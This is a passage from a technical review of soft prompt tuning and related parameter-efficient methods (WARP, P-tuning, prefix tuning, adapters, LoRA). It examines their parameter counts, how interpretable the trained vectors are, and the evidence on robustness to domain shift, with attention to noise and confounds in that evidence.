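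The extra training helped at every size. Without it, only two of the five models worked well, and the mid-sized ones scored 0% on many tasks because they copied pieces of the input or returned nothing, and never produced a valid label. Putting a placeholder at the start of every correct response, to make the task look more like T5's pre-training, barely helped. Fine-tuning easily removes this behavior, but a soft prompt has to work with the frozen model as it is, so a poor result may come from the model's pre-training rather than the task.

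Each of these settings again mattered least for T5-XXL, the largest model. Early results from small models are therefore a poor guide to how well soft prompts would work on a current model.

### What the trained vectors resemble

A soft prompt consists of vectors of the same kind as word embeddings, so one can look up the words closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues did this using cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. The five words nearest to a trained vector were usually related in meaning, as with "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors showed no such grouping.

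The class names were often among the nearest words, even when training started from random numbers instead of the class names, so training seems to store the possible answers in the prompt. Prompts trained on BoolQ often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" nearby, and about a fifth of the BoolQ questions concern nature or science. A soft prompt may therefore encode something about the subject matter of its training data as well as the task. If so, it could be partly fitted to the source domain even though the model is not.

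The words nearest to the soft prompt's vectors made little sense when read in sequence, and in longer prompts several vectors often had the same neighbours. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), replacing each vector with its nearest token produces gibberish and loses all of the improvement from the soft prompt. So a vector's usefulness comes from how it differs from the nearest word. The vectors may be hard to interpret because pre-training never uses the points between token embeddings, so nothing forces those points to have a readable meaning.

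Researchers have since tried other ways to turn soft prompts into text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to take a soft prompt as input and write a matching text prompt.

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple studied what a soft prompt makes the model do, which is easier than reading the vectors themselves. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), they trained soft prompts to help a model find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs and medical scans. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects in each training image, and the team condensed the descriptions into one written instruction. This instruction, given to the original model without any soft prompt, did about as well as the best automatic search for wording.

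Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, studied the shape that the soft prompt's vectors form instead of relating the vectors to words. They treated each vector as a point and measured how large a radius around each point is needed for the points to join into a single cluster. On a set of school mathematics problems, this radius had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. Both could rise just because training has gone on for longer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the shape matters. They also added a penalty to the training loss to encourage the shapes associated with high accuracy, and report faster training and better scores.

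### Related methods and where they act

The methods in the table all add a small number of trainable values to a large pretrained model, but in different places.

| Method | What training changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | A few vectors | Input, before the text |
| WARP | A few vectors, plus one vector per class | Input, around the text, and output |
| P-tuning | A few vectors, produced by a small network | Input, at chosen places in a template |
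| Prefix tuning | Attention keys and values for a few extra positions | Every layer |
| P-tuning v2 | The same, plus a new classification head | Every layer and the output |
| Adapters | Small new layers | Inside every layer |
| LoRA | Small additions to existing weight matrices | Inside every layer, usually in attention |

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) is the closest to prompt tuning. It adds trainable vectors before, between and after the input sentences, along with a mask marker, and feeds the result to RoBERTa. It then scores each class at the marker using a new vector trained for that class, instead of comparing the probabilities of label words. With 20 prompt vectors and three classes, that makes 23 × 1,024 = 23,552 trained parameters.

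Adding prompt vectors to the class vectors raised the average score over eight GLUE tasks from 72.4 to 78.8 with one prompt vector, 82.1 with eight and 84.8 with 20. Lester and colleagues point out that this design can produce only a class, whereas prompt tuning lets the model generate any text.

*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proposed P-tuning because small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects. In one test, BERT completed statements about where places are. It got 31.4% right with the prompt "[X] is located in which country? [Y]." and 51.1% when "In" was added before the blank. P-tuning replaces the template's words with trainable vectors in the same positions, for example three before the subject, three after it and three at the end. During training, a small neural network generates the vectors so that they depend on one another. The researchers discard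 this network afterwards. For some tasks they also kept a real token, such as a question mark after the second sentence, which made a large difference on RTE.

P-tuning refers to two different procedures. In the tests of factual knowledge, the model stayed frozen and only the prompt vectors were trained. On SuperGLUE, Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained the vectors and all of the model's weights together, which is closer to prompt-based fine-tuning. A later claim that P-tuning is robust could therefore refer to either procedure.

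With the model frozen, P-tuning raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.3%. AutoPrompt, which searches for prompt words automatically, reached 43.3%. The researchers concluded that models know more facts than people had thought. However, the prompt vectors were trained on data that resembled the test set, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common for each kind of question.

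#### Vectors at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds trainable positions to every layer rather than only to the input. For each position in a text, attention computes a key, which determines how much weight other positions give it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Prefix tuning trains the keys and values of the added positions directly. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers, so a prefix of ten positions needs 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 parameters. A soft prompt of ten vectors for the same model needs 10,240.

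Training the prefix values directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix together with a large feedforward network that turned it into the prefix. This added many parameters during training, but afterwards they could discard the network and keep only the prefix. When data was scarce, it also helped to start the prefix from the values that real words produce, and even irrelevant words such as "elephant" worked better than random numbers.

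Li and Liang tested whether prefix tuning needs trained vectors at every layer by training them only at the input of GPT-2 medium, which is essentially prompt tuning on a model with 345 million weights. The model had to describe a restaurant from a table of facts, and its output was scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100. Prefix tuning scored 69.7 and fine-tuning 68.2. Ten input vectors scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9, so a longer prompt did not make up for the lack of trained vectors at the other layers. Given the results with T5, the lower scores may be due to the size of the model. Prefix tuning also did better than fine-tuning on topics absent from the training data, one of the first hints that freezing a model might help under domain shift.

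P-tuning v2 applies prefix tuning to classification and to tasks that label each word of a text. Liu, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the idea isn't new and present the method as a careful implementation. Adding vectors at every layer explains most of its advantage in the BoolQ table. When they added vectors to only some layers of BERT-large, later layers always worked better, and on RTE, layers 17 to 24 alone worked almost as well as all the layers.

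It also replaces label words with a randomly initialized classification head. "Prompt" is therefore a loose description, since the method has no template and no response to map to an answer. With full training sets, this change did not lower scores. The head scored 88.4 on RTE and 84.8 on BoolQ, compared with 86.6 and 84.6 for label words. The comparison did not include small training sets, where label words should help most.

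#### Adapters and LoRA

Adapters, from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), are older than soft prompts. An adapter shrinks a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. Each layer gets two adapters. With d = 1,024 and m = 64, one adapter has about 2 × 1,024 × 64 = 131,072 weights.

Adapters slow the model down because they run in sequence with its own layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured this delay on GPT-2 medium at 21% to 30% for one short input at a time, and 2% or 3% for 32 long inputs at once.

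LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids the delay. A layer of the model mostly multiplies vectors by weight matrices, and LoRA adds a second, cheaper path next to a frozen matrix W₀:

h = W₀x + BAx

A reduces the vector x to r numbers, where r is called the rank, and B expands them back into a full-length vector. If W₀ has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights and r is 8, then A and B have 8,192 weights each. Adapting two matrices in each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers takes 786,432 weights, in line with the 0.8 million that Hu and colleagues report. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as if nothing had been added.

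After training, one can compute W₀ + BA once and store the result, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. For GPT-3, the update takes up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for a full copy of the model.

The next table gives RoBERTa-large's average scores on eight GLUE tasks. The figures come from the WARP and LoRA papers, which use the same fine-tuning result as their baseline.

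| Method | Trained numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen model's output | up to 3,072 | 71.0 |
| WARP, 20 prompt vectors | under 25,000 | 84.8 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 88.3 |
| LoRA | 0.8 million | 89.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 355 million | 88.9 |

LoRA matched fine-tuning here on a model where input vectors could not. But LoRA also trains more than 30 times as many parameters as WARP, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from acting inside the model and how much from training more parameters.

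Hu and colleagues found that prefix tuning was hard to optimise and that its scores did not rise steadily as they added parameters. They also objected that a soft prompt or prefix takes up room that the input could use. Their method, LoRA, can approach full fine-tuning as its rank r grows, whereas a longer soft prompt soon stops helping. This comparison does not establish whether that limit matters for new domains.

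### Soft prompts in 2025 and 2026

LoRA is more widely used than prompt tuning in ordinary practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as "Standard" and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning as "Niche", and it describes prompt tuning as weaker on complex tasks. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) observe that most people adapting models that predict the next word choose LoRA or a variant. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) attributes part of LoRA's appeal to its adjustable rank, which users can raise if they have more memory and computing power.

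Comparisons of the methods have been less careful than this consensus might suggest. Belanec and colleagues complain that researchers who propose new soft-prompt methods often copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning them. Their own benchmark tests seven methods with Llama 3 8B on 27 datasets, using one shared default learning rate of 0.00005. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, 6,000 times higher. The two teams used different optimisers, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a soft prompt might barely move from its starting values at a rate suited to LoRA.

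Researchers who tuned the learning rate have found soft prompts competitive with LoRA. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) compares 100 soft-prompt vectors with a LoRA update that has the same number of trained values, using each to train Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion weights to imitate a safer system. Soft prompts gave larger safety gains at all seven learning rates tested. But matching the parameter counts forces LoRA down to a very low rank, and in practice people use LoRA with far more parameters.

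Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple gave each method ten labelled images per domain. They tested LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128 so that it could use as many trained parameters as it needed. They scored each method by mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the real objects on a scale from 0 to 100. A hand-written prompt scored 11.3, and the best automatic search for wording scored 12.5. LoRA peaked at 14.2 with 174.6 million trained parameters. A soft prompt of one to three vectors matched that score with an average of 7,168 trained parameters.

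Placing the vectors between the image and the text scored 10.0 on a subset of the domains, against 8.4 for the usual place at the front. Starting from the embedding of a blank space worked best, so that the prompt changes nothing at first. All the main results are single runs, and scores varied by 20–28% between random seeds, so the tie at 14.2 is only approximate.

LoRA at that rank also lowered the model's score on a test of general questions about images by 35%, while prompt tuning caused no loss. That zero loss applies to the model with the prompt removed, and it is guaranteed because the weights never change. A LoRA update can also be removed, so the difference matters mainly when the adapted model must still perform its original tasks.

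The same researchers tested soft prompts and LoRA on a model that controls a robot, using three tasks. On the two tasks the robot could barely do, a soft prompt matched or beat LoRA. On the third, which it could already do, LoRA improved the robot's performance and the soft prompt made it worse.

Text prompts are an alternative to soft prompts that needs no training and no access to the model's weights. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, training soft prompts to make Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B give fewer false answers and answer "I don't know" more often. The models were scored on five question sets with a measure that penalises a wrong answer more than "I don't know". The soft prompt scored higher than every text prompt and no prompt in nine of the ten model-dataset combinations. It beat the next best option by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

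Some of these margins are tiny. On one set of 217 questions, the soft prompt raised Gemma's accuracy from 30.88% to 31.33%, a difference of one question. The Gemma model also had not been instruction-tuned, which puts written instructions at a disadvantage. Telling it to reply "I don't know" when unsure lowered its score on all five sets. The researchers compared the soft prompt with LoRA on the number of trained parameters but not on accuracy.

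Some current work uses soft prompts because the model has to stay as it is. In *SPADE* (2026), a method for detecting AI-written text, the researchers train one soft prompt for AI-written text and one for human-written text. To classify a new text x, they compare how probable the frozen model finds it after each prompt:

score = log Pr(x | AI prompt) − log Pr(x | human prompt)

A positive score means that the AI prompt accounts for the text better. An earlier detector adapted its model with LoRA. SPADE avoids LoRA because it would change the model, and the aim was to study how the original model responds to a prompt.

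## Experiments that train on one dataset and test on another

The main evidence that prompt tuning resists domain shift comes from a short section of *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant trained T5 on one dataset, either by fine-tuning all its weights or by training only a soft prompt, and then tested it on other datasets. *From Weights to Activations*, a 2026 overview of ways to adapt language models, rates soft prompts as good at generalisation and cites only Lester et al. as evidence.

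### From SQuAD to six other question sets

The source dataset was SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages. The six target datasets came from MRQA 2019, a competition whose organisers put existing question-answering datasets into one format. Lester and colleagues used only SQuAD scores to decide when to stop training, so neither method used target data.

The table gives F1 scores with the standard deviation between runs.

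| Tested on | Kind of text | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Gain from prompt tuning | Source drop of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 | – |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 | 40.6 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 | 17.0 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 | 35.1 |
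| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 | 6.5 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 | 26.0 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 | 26.0 |

The two methods tied on SQuAD, so a difference on another dataset isn't simply due to one of them learning the source task better. Prompt tuning scored higher on four of the six target datasets, with an average gain of 2.0 points. That gain came entirely from TextbookQA, and on the other five datasets prompt tuning averaged 0.1 points worse.

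Some of the smaller gaps may also be noise. The paper reports three runs for its other experiments but doesn't give the number of runs for this one. If this one also used three, the standard error of each gap is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. On BioASQ that is √((0.4² + 0.3²) / 3) ≈ 0.29, so the gain of 1.2 is about four standard errors. On DROP the standard error is about 1.5, nearly as large as the 1.8-point loss.

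With so few runs, a gap of less than about three standard errors could easily be chance. By that standard, prompt tuning does better on TextbookQA and BioASQ, the result on RE is borderline, and the results on the other three sets are inconclusive. RACE is also small, with 674 questions in the MRQA version, so a gain of 0.9 points is only about six questions.

### Whether the gains grow with the shift

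Lester and colleagues say that prompt tuning helps more when the shift is larger, citing its gains on textbooks and biomedical articles. They also note that DROP, where fine-tuning did better, uses Wikipedia text like SQuAD, which would make it one of the smallest shifts.

In this argument, the size of a shift depends on where the passages come from. RE also uses Wikipedia, and prompt tuning did slightly better there. By contrast, *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) leaves DROP out of its tests because it is "so far out-of-domain" for a model trained on SQuAD. Many of DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic, even if its passages look familiar. If a domain is a joint distribution of inputs and labels, this can be a large shift.

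The source drop is another rough measure of the shift. From the largest drop to the smallest, the gains are 12.5 on TextbookQA, 0.9 on RACE, −1.2 on DuoRC, −1.8 on DROP, 1.2 on BioASQ and 0.4 on RE. Without TextbookQA, larger drops don't appear to go with larger gains. The paper includes no models trained on the target sets, so we can't tell how much of each drop is due to the target set's difficulty.

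### Transfer between two paraphrase tasks

The second experiment used two datasets. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles, labeled as paraphrases or not. Lester and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
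| QQP | MRPC | Fine-tuning | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
| QQP | MRPC | Prompt tuning | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |
| MRPC | QQP | Fine-tuning | 74.9 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| MRPC | QQP | Prompt tuning | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.3 |

When trained on QQP and tested on MRPC, prompt tuning scored 3.2 points higher in accuracy and 3.1 higher in F1. In the other direction, it scored 0.5 points higher in accuracy and 1.2 lower in F1, both within the noise. The paper doesn't report either method's scores on the source dataset for these experiments, so the gain on MRPC might reflect a better paraphrase classifier in general rather than resistance to the shift.

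The very small spread of the soft-prompt results in this table may be unusual. *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation* (2022) tests the same two transfers with several soft-prompt methods. One of them, SPOT, reached 65.7 ± 3.4 accuracy from QQP to MRPC and 60.9 ± 4.6 in the other direction. The set-ups differ, so the averages aren't comparable, but with a spread that large, three runs could not reliably detect a gain of 3.2 points.

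### The frozen-model explanation

Lester and colleagues suggest that freezing the model protects its general language understanding. For example, if the answer to a SQuAD question is usually in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, fine-tuning can build this superficial cue into the weights, and the model will then pick the wrong sentence in a dataset where the pattern does not hold. A soft prompt can only influence how the existing weights process the text, so it should have less room to memorise such cues.

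The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because it never measures whether either model relies on cues. Fine-tuning also differs from prompt tuning in more than one way, since it changes the pretrained weights and trains far more parameters. In the paper's main experiments, the frozen T5 had received extra training in continuing ordinary text, while the fine-tuned T5 had not. If the researchers kept those settings here, the two methods started from different models.

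The section on domain shift also doesn't give the size of the T5 model used and reports only one result per method, so it can't show whether prompt tuning's advantage grows or shrinks with model size. To separate the effects of model size, freezing the model, and training few parameters, one would need to test methods that freeze the model but train many added parameters, and methods that train only part of the original model, each at several model sizes.

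### Prefix tuning on unseen topics

Li and Liang made some of these comparisons in their work on prefix tuning, which keeps the model frozen and trains vectors at every layer. They used WebNLG, where the model turns a list of facts into sentences. The training examples cover nine categories of subject, such as monuments, and half of the test set covers five categories absent from training. The table gives BLEU scores, and the percentages are the number of parameters each method trains relative to the model's size.

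| Model | Method | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | Fine-tuning of the top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters (3%) | 60.4 | 48.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | Adapters (0.1%) | 54.5 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | Prefix tuning (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 large | Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 | 22.2 |
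| GPT-2 large | Prefix tuning | 63.4 | 47.7 | 15.7 |

Adapters did about as well as prefix tuning on unseen categories. Both keep the pretrained weights frozen, which fits the frozen-model explanation. Training fewer parameters does not seem to explain their performance, since the larger adapters scored 3.2 points higher on unseen categories than the smaller ones. Freezing most of the model was not enough either, since training only the top two layers gave the lowest score on unseen categories and a drop almost as large as full fine-tuning did.

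Prefix tuning's advantage over fine-tuning on unseen categories shrank from 17.9 points with GPT-2 medium to 4.6 with GPT-2 large. Most of the change came from fine-tuning, which gained 15.4 points on unseen categories with the larger model but only 1.1 on seen ones. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a big advantage with a much larger model.

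The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the tuning method. A fully fine-tuned T5-large, which Li and Liang list as the best earlier result, scored 52.8 on unseen categories, higher than every model in the table. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) cites a 9.7-point gap between T5-large and BART-large on the same categories, about twice what prefix tuning gained on GPT-2 large.

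Li and Liang also tested BART-large on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. When they trained on news and tested on sport, prefix tuning scored 31.51 on ROUGE-L, an overlap measure like BLEU, and fine-tuning scored 30.26. When they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news topics, the scores were 31.47 and 31.15. On the ordinary XSum test, fine-tuning scored 37.25 and prefix tuning 36.05, so prefix tuning scored higher here only when the test topics were new. Li and Liang thought that preserving the pretrained weights probably helped, but they called the reason for the gains an open question.

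### Repeats on other models and tasks

Xu, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation*, repeated the news-to-sport test on GPT-style models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Prefix tuning again scored higher than fine-tuning, by 23.86 to 23.07 on the smaller model and 28.85 to 27.74 on the larger one. It also scored higher in all four comparisons when they trained on XSum and tested on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

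The result did not hold for dialogue, where Xu and colleagues scored models by how much probability each gave to the real replies. Prefix tuning did worse than fine-tuning in seven of nine comparisons on new domains or datasets, and better in two that used the largest model, which had 8.3 billion weights. Adapters did worse than fine-tuning in only three of the nine. Xu and colleagues left input-level prompt tuning out of these tests because it had done much worse than prefix tuning and adapters on the ordinary XSum test.

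They also varied the amount of source data. Fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-weight model on 5,000 XSum examples gave a score of 17.97 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but the score fell to 14.20 with about 200,000 examples. Prefix tuning's score also fell, from 19.19 to 15.43, even though the model was frozen. Each XSum summary is a single sentence, so more training may have taught both methods a style that does not suit the other dataset.

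The largest test of the claim on question answering found no benefit. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other sets, including all six that Lester and colleagues used. Models that score higher on SQuAD usually score higher elsewhere too, so they first fitted a trend to the fully fine-tuned models. They then asked whether a method did better on the other sets than its SQuAD score would predict:

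Effective robustness = average score on the other sets − score predicted from SQuAD

Suppose that fully fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD average 50 on other datasets. A prefix-tuned model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 52 on the others would then have an effective robustness of 52 − 50 = 2. In fact, prefix tuning, adapters and LoRA were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning.

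This is strong evidence against a general benefit from freezing, but it doesn't contradict every part of the original result. The study did not include soft prompts at the input. It also relied mainly on averages, and a gain of 12.5 points on one of 15 datasets would raise the average by only 0.8 points. However, Awadalla and colleagues say that most individual datasets followed the same pattern as the average.

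The methods that stood out had less training on SQuAD or none. Scores dropped less on the other datasets for models that answered without examples or used in-context learning. However, the best fully fine-tuned model scored about as well on those datasets as the best in-context model, and over 10 points higher on SQuAD. Prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples was also more robust than head-based fine-tuning, but for GPT models this advantage shrank as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

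Full fine-tuning can sometimes be improved without freezing any weights. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) adds a penalty that makes the model less sensitive to small random changes in its internal vectors. With this penalty, models trained on SQuAD had a higher average F1 on the MRQA sets over five runs. Awadalla and colleagues tested two other methods designed to make fine-tuning more robust and found no noticeable gain.

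### Freezing the model while keeping the soft prompt

In *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of freezing. They trained models to extract facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes in the MIMIC-III database, then tested them on notes from the University of Washington. They used soft prompts with a frozen model and with one whose weights they also trained. The table shows F1 scores for a clinical model with 3.9 billion weights.

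| Prompt | Model weights | MIMIC notes | Washington notes | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Trained | 84.82 | 81.24 | 3.58 |
| Soft | Trained | 86.04 | 81.29 | 4.75 |
| Soft | Frozen | 85.79 | 82.97 | 2.82 |

On the Washington notes, replacing the written prompt with a soft one made almost no difference when the model's weights were also trained. Freezing the weights then added 1.7 points. Freezing added about 1.5 points on a model with 8.9 billion weights, and 1.2 to 1.3 points on a second task, finding relations between the extracted facts.

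Peng and colleagues used one source and one target dataset and did not report the spread between runs. They put trainable vectors at every layer, amounting to 2.5% to 6% of the parameters. Freezing the model still reduces the number of trained values, so the effects of freezing and of training fewer values are not fully separate. But the trained share is hundreds of times larger than in the standard prompt for T5-XXL, so the benefit does not seem to require a tiny number of trained values. Frozen models with 345 million weights or fewer lagged by 4 to 5 points on the source, and Peng and colleagues did not test them on the Washington notes.

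Prompt tuning can overfit even though the model's weights are frozen. Some of the best support for the idea that it helps more when the shift is large comes from *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (Vu et al., 2022), which trained mT5, a multilingual T5, to summarise English articles and then tested it on articles in other languages. With the 13-billion-weight model, prompt tuning scored 37.4 on Thai, against 30.1 for fine-tuning, although it was far behind on English.

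However, both methods often produced English summaries of articles in other languages. The model wrote more unwanted English when Vu and colleagues trained a soft prompt for longer or used a longer prompt. On Thai, increasing the prompt from one vector to ten raised the summary score by 4.8 points, but increasing it to 100 lowered both the score and the share of output in Thai. Evidently, a soft prompt can store patterns from the source data if it has enough vectors and training.

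Vu and colleagues used 250 validation examples in the target language to decide when to stop training, so the experiment isn't pure domain generalisation. They also report that fine-tuning usually did better than prompt tuning on standard cross-lingual tests, such as classification, where the model does not have to write in the target language.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent work gives reasons for caution but includes few direct replications. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey of models that link images and text, warns that prompt tuning may fall behind full fine-tuning when the gap between distributions is large. This need not contradict what Lester and colleagues found, because the survey seems to be about tasks far from the pre-training data, which a few vectors may not be enough to learn. A soft prompt could have this weakness and still lose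 less performance than fine-tuning when the test data differ from the training data.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, tested soft prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to classify whether one event in a patient's notes came before, after or during another. Soft prompts of 32 or 64 vectors scored about 49% on the source dataset, while LoRA on a compressed copy of the model reached 89%. About 54% of the test pairs have the answer "before", so the soft-prompted model did worse than it would have by giving that answer every time.

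The learning rate for soft prompts was very low (0.0002), as in the benchmark by Belanec and colleagues, so the prompts may have barely trained. He and colleagues tested only the best version of each model on a second dataset, drawn from published case reports, and that version was always one adapted with LoRA. Their results therefore don't show how well a soft prompt on Llama 3.1 would perform on new data.

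## Experiments that hold out a whole domain, and training methods meant to help

A single dataset gives a training method no way to separate patterns that belong to the task from patterns specific to that dataset. With data from several domains, a method can search for patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers usually test such methods on one domain at a time, after training on the others.

### The leave-one-domain-out design

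This design needs labelled examples of one task from several domains. Researchers train on all but one domain, test on the one left out, and repeat until every domain has been left out once. They then average the scores.

Jia and Zhang (2022), in *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Domain Generalization in Text Classification*, use Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. One run trains on 4,800 reviews from the last three groups and tests on 400 book reviews, and three more runs each hold out a different group. They do the same with a reduced version of MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from fiction, government documents, the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. Each MNLI run trains on about 10,000 pairs and tests on just under 2,000.

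Training uses no text from the target domain, so this is domain generalisation. Because each domain serves as the target in turn, researchers can't pick one that happens to suit their method.

The domain shifts in these experiments tend to be mild. The domains usually come from one dataset with one set of label definitions, so the texts change but the labels mean about the same thing. Four or five domains are also a small sample of the kinds of text a model may be used on.

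### The effect of a template alone

Jia and Zhang use prompt-based fine-tuning, training all the weights of RoBERTa-base on inputs placed in a template, so their results are not evidence about frozen models or prompt tuning. For the reviews, the template puts "It was" and a blank before the text, with "good" and "bad" as label words. For MNLI, it adds a few trainable vectors before the blank, and each class has two label words, such as "yes" and "true".

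Compared with head-based fine-tuning of the same model, the template raised average macro-F1 from 91.6 to 92.4 on the Amazon reviews and from 76.6 to 78.4 on MNLI. The Amazon gain amounts to about 13 of the 1,600 test reviews. The MNLI gain varied by domain, from 0.6 points on government documents to 3.6 on Slate.

Jia and Zhang expected a template to help because a classification head adds new weights, which can store information specific to the source domains. With a template, all domains share the same label words. But a template also helps when there is no shift, as Le Scao and Rush found on MNLI with a larger RoBERTa. Since Jia and Zhang don't report scores on the source domains, the 1.8 points could come mostly from this ordinary benefit.

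They tested their explanation by measuring how easily a classifier can tell the source domains apart from the model's internal vectors. Their measure, the proxy A-distance, is usually defined as 2 × (1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. On MNLI the distance averaged 0.94 with a head and 0.75 with a template, which correspond to classifier accuracies of about 74% and 69%. The template therefore made the domains only a little harder to tell apart. These distances are between source domains, while theoretical bounds on target error depend on the distance from source to target.

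### Label-word drift

Sharing label words across domains causes a problem because people praise different things in different words. Jia and Zhang suggest that a model is more likely to predict "helpful" or "well-written" for a good book and "amazing" or "real" for a good film. A verbaliser that uses only "good" and "bad" in every domain does not count these words.

Suppose the model fills the blank for a positive film review with "good" 20% of the time and "bad" 2%. For an equally positive book review, it gives "helpful" 40%, "good" 3% and "bad" 2%. A softmax restricted to "good" and "bad" gives a positive probability of 0.20 / 0.22 ≈ 0.91 for the film and 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60 for the book. The model assigns more probability to praise in both cases, but for the book most of the evidence is in "helpful", which is not in the verbaliser. Ordinary training does not correct this directly, because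 its loss depends only on the ratio of "good" to "bad".

### Aligning the source domains

Jia and Zhang's first remedy, vocabulary distribution alignment, trains the model to fill the blank with similar words in every source domain. For each domain d and class y, they average the model's probabilities for every word v in the vocabulary:

q_{d,y}(v) = average of p(v | x) over the training texts x from domain d with label y

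They then penalise differences between these averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

L_vocab = Σ_y Σ_{d≠d′} KL(q_{d,y} ‖ q_{d′,y}), where KL(q ‖ q′) = Σ_v q(v) · log(q(v) / q′(v))

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "amazing", "helpful" and "good", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for positive film reviews and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for positive book reviews. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.64 in either direction. It drops to zero if both domains move to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The penalty only pushes the two distributions to match, and "good" is no more probable than before, so the ordinary classification loss still has to separate the label words.

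The second remedy, feature distribution alignment, acts on the vector that the model computes at the blank, before it becomes word probabilities. For each class and each pair of source domains, a small classifier g learns to tell from this vector which domain a text came from. Its loss is:

L_domain = −Σ_y Σ_{d<d′} [ Σ_{x in d, label y} log g(d | x) + Σ_{x in d′, label y} log g(d′ | x) ]

The training is adversarial. The small classifiers change to lower this loss while the language model changes to raise it, which removes information about the domain from the vectors. The complete objective is:

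minimise over the language model: L_label + L_vocab − (minimum over the classifiers of L_domain)

This takes six small classifiers with three source domains and two classes, and 18 with MNLI's four source domains and three classes. The number grows with the square of the number of domains. Both methods require the domain of each training text to be known, but neither uses text from the target domain.

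Treating each class separately matters. When Jia and Zhang aligned the vocabulary of whole domains instead, the scores were 92.1 and 77.8, slightly worse than with the template alone. Positive and negative reviews should produce different words, so pushing them together works against the task.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. For the last four rows, the researchers trained on all of the Amazon reviews or all of the MNLI domains and tested on a different dataset.

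| Target | Head | Template | Template and both remedies | Trained with target data |
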